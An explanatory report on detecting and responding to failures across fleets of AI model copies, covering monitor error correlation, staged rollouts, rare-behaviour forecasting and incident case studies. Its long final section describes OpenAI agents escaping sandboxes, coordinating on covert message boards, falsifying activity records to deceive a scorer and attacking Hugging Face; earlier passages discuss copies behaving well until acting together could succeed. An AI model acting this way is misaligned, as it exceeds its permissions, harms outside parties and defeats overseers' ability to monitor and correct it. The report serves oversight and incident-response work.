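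A majority vote can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model that was.

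Choosing a monitor from another company makes less difference than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both do so is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

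Applied to two monitors that each miss a certain share of exploits, the formula gives these results:

| Each monitor misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. In the table, switching one monitor to another family reduces the exploits that both monitors miss by about a fifth, while halving each monitor's own miss rate reduces them by more than half. The measured benefit of switching was smaller, as pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims and pairs from different families both accepted 8.9%. With another reading method, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

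The same researchers found a way to prove, without knowing the right answers, that two models share some errors. They gave both models a pair of opposite claims, exactly one of which had to be true. For the hospital program, the claims could be that it works on new records and that it fails on them. If both monitors accept both claims, both have accepted the false one. Among the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could confirm at least 11% without labelled answers. It can't expose monitors that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers look like correct ones.

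Sometimes a monitor misses a problem that it could recognise if it were told what to check. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models had to decide whether to block a value that another system had supplied. In the clearest condition, they only had to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, such as a date rather than a name in a date field. The models averaged 60.9% accuracy, although a 20-line program could make the decision perfectly. Adding one sentence that told them to compare the value with the field raised their accuracy to at least 99.7%.

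The models in these studies mostly answered short questions, so monitors that read long sessions of an agent's work may share more or fewer mistakes than these models did. Even so, relying only on language models to check each other would be unwise. A developer that knows about an exploit can write a simple program to look for it or tell the monitor exactly what to compare. For unknown exploits, the developer needs checks that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as hidden records and random samples that people read.

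### Nobody has all the records

A popular model may run on its developer's own service, through several cloud companies and inside thousands of other firms' products. Privacy terms may stop the developer from keeping or reading many of the records of this use. If the weights can be downloaded, anyone can run copies without sending the developer any records.

Even a developer that runs the service can take weeks to understand a fault that affects only some copies of its model. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains three separate infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic offered Claude through its own interface and two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and ran it on three kinds of hardware.

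Three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's performance. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another was a misconfiguration that corrupted output, and the third arose in the software that translates the model's calculations for Google's chips. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), complaints about Claude looked like normal variation at first. Anthropic began to investigate in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

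| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Users begin to report worse answers |
| August 31 | In the worst hour, the routing fault affects 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| September 2 | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration |
| September 4 | Anthropic corrects the routing and removes the chip-related fault from one model |
| September 12 | Anthropic removes the chip-related fault from another model and announces that it has found the causes |
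| September 16 | The routing repair is complete on Vertex AI |
| September 17 | Anthropic declares the incident resolved |
| September 18 | The routing repair is complete on Amazon Bedrock |

Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports the 16% figure, and FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* gives most of the repair dates. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), includes its announcements from September 12 and 17.

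A fault that affects only part of the traffic is hard to see in an average. Suppose the routing fault spoiled one in ten of the answers it affected. Even in the worst hour, when it affected 16% of requests, it would have spoiled only 1.6% of all answers. Three simultaneous faults are even harder to untangle, because each affects different users and repairing one doesn't stop complaints about the others. These faults were also accidents, so nothing in the system was trying to avoid detection, and all the affected copies were running on services where Anthropic or its partners could make repairs.

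Breaking the totals down by server, hardware and cloud service makes a local fault much easier to find. In the earlier example, 1,000 exploiting copies in a million sessions raised the total number of flags by 4.9 standard deviations. If all 1,000 work for one firm that accounts for 10,000 of the sessions, that firm's total rises by about 49 standard deviations.

Separate records have the opposite effect when the exploit is spread evenly. If K firms each hold an equal share of the records, each firm sees a signal weaker by a factor of √K. With 100 firms, a signal of 4.9 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.5, so no firm has reason to suspect a problem. The developer therefore needs both the overall total and the breakdown.

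The firms can produce the total without sharing any conversations. Each can run the same classifier on its own records and report only how many sessions it had and how many the classifier flagged. Summing each count across all 100 firms restores the signal of 4.9, provided their ordinary false flags don't all rise and fall together. However, the firms can count only exploits they have agreed to look for. To find a new one, somebody has to compare the flagged sessions to see what they have in common, which requires at least summaries of their contents.

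Users who download the weights may keep no records and have no obligation to report anything. The developer can run copies of the model on its own test tasks, which may reveal an exploit that was in the weights at release. These tests won't reveal an exploit that a user's copies picked up from a shared memory or tool library, or from further training on the user's machines.

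## Whether there is time to act after the alarm

Even a prompt alarm is only useful if people can act before the harm becomes serious. In the hospital example, they needed six hours to act, most of which they spent working out what the alarm meant and agreeing on what to do.

### The steps of a response

| Step | What people do | Time in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Read the alert | Almost none, since staff are at work on a Monday morning |
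| Interpreting | Read the suspect code and conclude that the exploit is real | 2 hours |
| Deciding | Agree to suspend the copies and their programs | 3 hours |
| Stopping | Carry out the suspension | 1 hour |
| Repairing | Remove the exploit and correct the work it affected | Begins after the six hours |

A faster off switch would save at most an hour. Managers could save up to three hours by agreeing in advance on what would make them suspend the fleet. But when copies install their own programs, staff have only 90 minutes to act, and reading the code alone takes two hours, so they would have to restrict the copies before knowing whether the alarm was real.

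*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how AI developers should handle incidents, recommends automatic restrictions for failures that move too fast for people to respond to. It also lists many measures short of a shutdown, such as blocking some users, capping the number of prompts, removing particular tools or stopping the model from carrying out tasks by itself.

Milder measures can be justified with less certainty. Suppose a real exploit would cost $20 million if nobody stopped it, and suspending the whole fleet would cost $2 million. Suspension is worthwhile only if the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being real. Withdrawing the copies' permission to install programs is worthwhile at any chance above 0.5%, if it costs $100,000 and prevents the same harm. Staff could withdraw the permission at 09:05 and read the code afterwards.

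### Reversible, cumulative and irreversible harm

Bad answers often do reversible harm, so the warning window can last for days. OpenAI took until the fifth day to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update, and most users could get better answers afterwards. The Grok team responded faster in July 2025, when an update accidentally gave its chatbot outdated instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before the team disabled the chatbot on X. The team could correct the instructions, but people had already read the posts.

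When money or data is lost every minute, the harm adds up, so the time available to act depends on how large a loss counts as serious. Suppose each copy using an exploit wastes $1 a minute. If 50,000 copies use it from the start, a six-hour response costs $18 million and a three-hour response costs $9 million. If 100 copies use it at first and the number doubles every hour, a six-hour response costs about $545,000 and a three-hour response about $61,000. While an exploit is still spreading, halving the response time therefore saves much more than half the loss.

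When harm is irreversible, even a quick response can come too late once the first harmful act has happened, such as publishing private medical records. A delay built into the action can leave time to stop it. For example, a bank that holds large transfers overnight has time to cancel them. The delay has to be longer than the whole response takes, including any night or weekend when nobody reads the alert.

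### One response for every copy

Because the copies share weights, engineers can study a fault on any copy if they have the input that triggered it. If the developer runs the copies itself, it can then roll them all back to an earlier version or give them all the same patch.

Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer on the evening of June 12, 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that the company saw no way to comply except by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic's suspension notice, reproduced in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), appeared at 8:50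 pm, about three and a half hours after the order.

This was a legal order, not a response to misbehaving copies, so Anthropic didn't have to investigate a fault first. Anthropic also didn't directly control some of the copies. According to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), it had to ask Amazon's cloud service to revoke access in all its regions.

The order also shows that people can disagree about what an alarm justifies. Officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the method was narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. It argued that this didn't justify recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If the government hadn't been able to settle the matter, the argument could have taken up much of a warning window.

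### What a shutdown leaves in place

Shutting down a model can harm customers who depend on it. Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records failed requests to Fable 5 through Netlify, a company that hosts websites. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers had a substitute. A fault shared by all of a developer's models would leave customers without one.

*Deployment Corrections* warns that a shutdown could cause deaths in some industries. It also predicts that developers will become more reluctant to withdraw models as more customers build on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. The paper recommends preparing fallback systems and listing safety-critical customers who could keep access during a restriction. But if the fault is in the weights, the copies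 serving those customers have it too.

A developer has even less control over weights that people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it or delete the old file, so someone who likes what the exploit does can keep using the old version.

Even when the developer can reach every copy, a rollback changes only what the copies do next. If a thousand hospitals have already installed programs that look up stored answers, those programs will keep running after the developer replaces the model. The developer has to find the hospitals, and each has to replace its program.

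A patch may also close one exploit without removing the copies' tendency to look for others. Suppose that copies store test answers in their programs in 2% of hard tasks, and that a filter then blocks every program containing a list of answers. If copies start to edit the test program instead, in 1.8% of hard tasks, the patch has prevented only a tenth of the cheating. A developer that counts only stored answers will think it has solved the problem, so it has to measure cheating of every kind before and after the patch. Waymo had a similar problem with freeway roadworks, where related failures returned after a software repair.

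### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks, runs partly in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. The update was one of the small configuration files that the sensor regularly receives to help it recognise new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the sensor expected 20 input fields and the file supplied 21. This made the sensor read memory outside the permitted range, which crashed Windows.

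The fault was obvious as soon as it struck. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the next day, estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of about 109,000 a minute. At that rate, more than a million machines would have received the file even if CrowdStrike had responded within ten minutes.

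Repairing the machines took much longer than withdrawing the update. Many machines crashed on every restart before they could download the corrected file, so people had to repair them by hand. Some encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on July 22. More than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by July 24, and about 99% by July 29, ten days after the update. Both figures include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had recovered by each date was lower.

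The file only crashed computers, but the consequences were serious. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* lists 3,000 cancelled flights, 11,800 delayed ones, cancelled surgeries and disrupted emergency call centres. Members of a House committee put the cost to businesses at more than $5 billion, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Earlier updates had given no sign of trouble. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says four files of the same type had worked as expected in March and April. On July 19, a bug in the program that checked such files let the faulty one through. CrowdStrike released the sensor's code in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, but not its configuration files. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates* reports that the company sent each of its 10 to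 12 daily content updates to all customers at once.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by releasing new weights cautiously but changing every copy's instructions at once. The Grok fault came from a change of this kind.

CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages. Meyers told Congress in *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024) that they now go to progressively larger groups of customers, so that the company can withdraw a bad one before it reaches most of them. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that sensors can now detect repeated crashes and recover without human help, and that customers can delay updates on their most important machines. If CrowdStrike had first sent the July file to one in every thousand of the affected machines, and still taken 78 minutes to withdraw it, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

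### How much a staged rollout can reveal

A staged rollout recreates the small-scale phase. Copies of the new version may all fail together, but only the customers who have it are affected. The CrowdStrike fault didn't depend on a rare trigger, so even a small first stage would have revealed it. But a small first stage can easily miss a rare exploit.

Suppose a developer releases a new coding model to a few customers and sees no failures in 10,000 sessions. If each session has an independent probability p of failing, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

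p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 10,000 sessions it gives 0.03%, and at that rate 100 million sessions would produce 30,000 failures.

| Sessions with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 100 million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 30 |

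To bring the last figure down to one, the developer would need 300 million sessions without a failure, three times as many as in the deployment it is trying to protect. A staged rollout therefore can't show that a large fleet is safe from a failure that must never happen.

A staged rollout can still prevent most of the harm from moderately rare failures. If 0.01% of sessions fail, a stage of 10,000 sessions has a 63% chance of including at least one failure. A stage of 100,000 is almost certain to include one and will have about ten on average, compared with 10,000 if all 100 million sessions ran on the new version.

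The rule assumes that the developer recognises every failure. If it recognises only half, 10,000 sessions with no recorded failure are consistent with 60,000 failures in 100 million sessions. If the sessions come from 100 customers, and each customer's sessions either all fail or all succeed, the developer has in effect only 100 observations and can't rule out a failure rate of 3%. The developer also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's early test of the flattering GPT-4o update found mainly that users liked it.

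A developer whose fleet handles 100 million sessions a day can collect 10,000 in about 15 minutes from 1% of its traffic. But the hospital's program might run for weeks before it receives a record that isn't in its list, so a 15-minute stage would miss the failure. Waymo had installed its faulty school-bus software on most of its cars, over nearly four weeks, before the first known case.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

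A developer can learn more from a small sample by measuring how close each session came to failing. A model that gives one good answer may still have a small chance of giving a bad one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. One of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words partly at random and the researchers collected 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

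Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such hidden chances to forecast what will happen in a larger deployment. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. They found that the riskiest queries roughly follow

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

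where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the sample. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −ln Q by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The pattern then predicts that one in 100,000 has at least a 2% chance. A sample of 1,000 queries would probably not include such a query, but it can provide enough information to predict one.

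The researchers tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of sample sizes, their forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close 72% of the time. These forecasts underestimated the query's risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72%.

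They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy its own weights elsewhere. On average, their forecasts of the highest probability that it would make such a choice were off by 5 percentage points. These were multiple-choice questions, though, and a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can help a developer decide whether to start the next stage, but a forecast of 100 failures could mean anywhere from ten to a thousand. Jones and colleagues tested deployments up to a thousand times as large as their samples, whereas going from 10,000 sessions to 100 million is a ten-thousandfold increase. They also assumed that later queries would resemble earlier ones, which may not hold if people start using a new model for new kinds of work.

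Measuring small probabilities can take many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then give each harmful answer a weight equal to

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain failing answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. The average over all the samples estimates the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. But they have to know which behaviour to look for, and rewording a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

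OpenAI forecasts a new model's behaviour by having the model continue past conversations, the method that Williams and colleagues tested. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, but a behaviour just below that limit could still occur nearly 500 times in 100 million messages.

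If tests reveal a problem before release, the developer can stop the release without having to recall anything. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled a model planned for October 2026. The model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

### Failures that a small release can't show

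Some exploits work only when many copies are running. Suppose staff can answer 600 approval requests an hour, and the full fleet sends 1,000. At an early stage with 1% of the fleet, the copies send only ten an hour, so staff keep up easily. With the full fleet, a backlog builds up, and a copy might get past the check if the system approves requests that nobody answers in time. The developer can predict the backlog by multiplying the early request rate by 100, but only if it measures that rate.

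Exploits that depend on contact between copies are harder to predict, because a first stage with 1% of the copies has only about one ten-thousandth as many pairs. If an exploit requires two particular kinds of copy to read each other's notes, and this would happen 100 times a day in the full fleet, it would happen about once in 100 days in the first stage.

A developer can partly solve this by updating every copy at a few firms instead of 1% of the copies everywhere. Updated copies at those firms would then work together as often as they would after a full release. However, those firms would bear all the harm if something went wrong, and the test would still miss exploits that need copies from many firms.

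A staged rollout also fails if copies behave well while they are few and misbehave once they are many. An AI that wants to act only when a joint attempt would succeed has no reason to act in the first stage. If its copies complete ten million sessions without a failure, the rule of three gives the same upper limit on the failure rate as for honest copies, 0.00003%, because the rule assumes that the rate won't change as the fleet grows.

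Realistic tests make it harder for a model to behave well only when it is being tested. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, whereas it recognised traditional tests almost every time. But a model that waits for a wide release only has to tell whether the release is still small, not whether a conversation is a test, and it could learn this from a public announcement or a customer's remark. Developers could include false signs of a wide release in their tests, but the model might wait for stronger evidence.

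## A test case: about 1,200 OpenAI agents in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents weren't waiting for a wide release before acting, and they made little effort to hide from people. But nearly all of them were copies of two models, and hundreds began the same forbidden activity within a day, so the incident is a rare real test of the two arguments about early warning.

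Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and its own response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used the agents' messages and written reasoning to reconstruct what they did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Cotra also wrote the 2022 essay about Magma and Alex.

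### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Retrieving the flag is a proxy for hacking skill, so an agent that gets it some other way defeats the purpose of the test.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that stop customers from using them to hack. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

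Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access. But the agents all installed software from a shared package store, so one agent could find what another had left there.

### Two months of small signs

Agents began passing messages during training, two months before the attack. On May 12, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, so it left a note in the package store asking for it. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own, and the store became an improvised message board.

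| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did | Time until the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first note for other agents | No known response | 60 days |
| About May 26 | Used the store to reach the internet | An internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access | 46 days |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym agents and advised that the run didn't have to stop | 14 days |
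| July 4 | Used the store so heavily that it stopped working | Staff began to investigate on July 5 | 7 days |
| July 5–6 | Lost their access to the store | Staff took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes the agents had exploited | 5–6 days |
| July 7 | Started new hacking tasks | OpenAI resumed the evaluations | 4 days |

People at OpenAI noticed something unusual three times in six weeks. On June 27, responders worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the company didn't pass this on to the leaders responsible for incident response. Eight days later, when staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the store, those leaders didn't know about the message board or see why the messages mattered.

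CyberScoop points out that OpenAI took the store offline only after it had failed. Staff erased the old messages, withdrew the login that the agents had shared, and reported a flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the store's software. These were sensible repairs for a fault in the store, but they didn't change the models or remove the tasks that had driven agents to look for a way out.

Training had meanwhile been making the behaviour worse. When an agent couldn't finish a task with the tools it had, it sometimes succeeded by probing the system around it, and the reward for finishing reinforced the probing. OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the research model and found that probing had become more common as training went on.

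The same review found that the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents had barely changed, but that more serious ones, such as those passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. A monitor that sorted unauthorised messages by severity could have caught this rise during training, but a simple count would have missed it.

Agents may also have harmed outsiders in this early period. Willison (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI agents had carried out an undisclosed attack in May on RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language.

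### The second wave

After the restart on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Some reached the public internet just after midnight, and agents later escaped their sandboxes by exploiting previously unknown flaws. By about 17:00 UTC on July 8, agents were exchanging messages on a new board. At about 23:00, an agent with no information about this board started another one, which became far more popular.

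Three hours after the first message on the second board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Going from one agent to 53 takes about 5.7 doublings, so the number of agents doubled about every 31 minutes, slightly faster than the Code Red worm. Over the next three hours, the number of agents rose only to 76. It climbed again when OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

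The worm equation assumes a fixed population, but OpenAI kept adding agents, so the early slowdown didn't mean the spread was nearly over. If an exploit's spread levels off in one batch of copies, the developer should expect it to resume when the next batch starts.

The behaviour came back within a day of the restart, even though staff had erased the board. The research model had trained during the weeks when the old board existed, and OpenAI believes that this made starting a new one more obvious to its copies. Two boards then started independently within hours. After that, agents joined mostly because they came across other agents' messages. The agent that started the popular board apparently didn't realise this, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

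### An impossible task as the common trigger

Agents on the board had mostly run into the same problem. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Many of these tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of their tasks, an agent can't use the intended flaw to get the flag, because not every flaw in a program gives an attacker a way in. The agents had learned not to give up, and OpenAI let some of them work for days. Agents were more likely to join the board when their tasks were harder and when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

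This also explains why most agents never joined. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task, and at most 27% of those joined. The trigger was common enough to affect hundreds of agents at once, but not all of them. A single agent with an easy task could have passed a long test without showing any sign of the problem.

Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it at once for full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how they got the flag. But they had read the ExploitGym research paper and believed the scorer would check this, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Some agents learned to falsify parts of their activity records, and investigators found small tests of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined.

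This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find information about how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found Hugging Face users' login details exposed online and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on July 11, an agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose confidential data, and other agents soon did the same.

Before that success, about 20% of the agents on the board were working on the attack. Within hours, over 90% were. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90% of them joined in. Other agents joined after they reached the board, bringing the total to about 700.

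Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but such reservations rarely changed what they did. One agent wrote that the attack was beyond the intended scope, but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another decided not to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

### How people found out

A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12, including the 11 that had done most to coordinate the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think some outside process probably ended the agents' sessions. The attack had therefore weakened considerably before Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. No one knows how far it would have gone if all the agents had kept running.

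Hugging Face did not know about OpenAI's agents, but it detected the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and said the company had used AI of its own to detect and analyse the intrusion. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's own alarm came two days later and at first seemed unrelated:

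| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems |
| July 19, 17:37 | Staff begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and contact Hugging Face, which has already replaced two of them |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |
| July 23 | OpenAI believes it has shut down every use of the research model's family |
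| July 25 | OpenAI ends all training and use of the research model |
| July 29 | Staff find one more version from the same family still running and shut it down |

The alarm came more than eight days after the first breach of Hugging Face, and it concerned later attacks by agents on OpenAI's own systems. Some of these agents were copies of another internal model. They used material that the earlier agents had left in the package store, where those agents' findings remained available after their sessions ended.

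Staff began the first shutdowns about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents gained deeper control of OpenAI's research systems. Finding every running version of the model took another ten days, even though OpenAI kept them all on its own machines.

A response time of five and a half hours would have been fast enough for the attack on Hugging Face if the alarm had come at its start, at 04:38 on July 11. The first shutdowns would then have come at about 10:12, nearly six hours before agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07. Within 13 hours of running those commands, the agents had gained administrator access to several groups of machines.

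### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had mainly monitored the written reasoning of coding agents used by its employees, and has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation. The company estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Under the new procedure, the system should also notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor finds worrying behaviour. If the people it pages can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

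If staff meet both targets, they respond within about an hour of the monitor's discovery. In OpenAI's reconstruction, that leaves at least 23 hours to spare, which would be an early warning. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what the agents had done, and a monitor that detects a known incident may miss one that looks different. The monitor's value also depends on how many false alarms staff have to handle on a normal day.

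The rule about uncertainty may help more than the faster alarm. On June 27, 14 days before the breach, staff knew that agents were exchanging messages but let the run continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run unless they could show the alarm was false, so even an alarm they only partly understood might have stopped it.

OpenAI has also begun to define in advance which kinds of behaviour require action, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who can order a pause. This should make it less likely that one team learns of a message board while another repairs the server it runs on. A similar idea is for a developer to state before a release which observations would make it suspend its fleet.

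### How the two arguments fare

The incident doesn't fit the claim that copies acting together remove the small-scale phase. Over a period of weeks, agents left notes, reached the internet and took control of the package store. Each was a limited failure that people could have learned from. By the definition used here, the sighting of about May 26 gave more than six weeks of early warning, but nobody treated it as a warning.

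The second wave fits the claim much better. The agents went from a fresh start to breaching another company in under four days, and OpenAI's first alarm came long after the breach, as the speed version of the argument predicts. People had time to respond after the earlier failures, but they repaired the store without fixing the cause and then faced a faster version of the same problem.

The claim that many copies produce a stronger signal also has some support. The July 4 outage happened because so many agents were using the store, and a single agent probably would not have caused it. But people saw a broken server and repaired it. A warning caused by heavy use can easily look like an ordinary technical fault, because heavy use by legitimate software can also cause an outage.

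After July 8, the signal became very large. The part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it. About 1.2 million belonged to the board, and most of the rest came from agents trying to cheat. Wijk and colleagues estimate that less than 5% of the entries outside the board looked like normal use. Checking what agents were putting in the store would almost certainly have revealed this, even with a poor classifier. OpenAI didn't detect the activity until July 19, after an alert about unusual use of accounts.

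None of the agents warned people about what was going on. Investigators found three to six transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent considered doing so. This is consistent with Shah and Hubinger's shared view that similarity makes one AI less likely to expose another. But some agents said they had no way to contact anyone, so a simple reporting channel might have led to a few warnings.

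The incident is harder to interpret for the strategy version, in which copies wait until acting together would succeed. The agents did show some of the abilities it requires. They had the correct flags within hours but held back because they expected the scorer to catch them. Copies can also evidently agree on when to act once they can communicate. On July 13, some agents had a working attack on the package store but waited for a signal from the others, and agents carried out the attack more than five hours later.

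Agents also helped each other by volunteering for experiments that could end their own sessions, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One had plenty of time left on its task but gave in when others urged it to sacrifice its run. Copies that care only about their own test scores should cooperate less than this. But many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

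In other ways, the agents were far from a disciplined conspiracy. They usually obeyed each other's requests to wait, but one announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. They also coordinated on a board that OpenAI's staff could read. When they tried to deceive, they usually targeted the automatic scorer. So the incident shows that copies can organise themselves quickly, but it doesn't test whether they could stay quiet for months to avoid alarming people.

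### What outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and spent six days on its premises over three visits. OpenAI limited their investigation to June 26 through July 13, and almost all the transcripts they saw were from July 7 or later. Their remit excluded the company's response and planned repairs. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what staff noticed in May and June and why they let the work continue.

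OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. It redacted details such as the exact number of agents launched and limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge considering how the report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators, but they stand by their findings.

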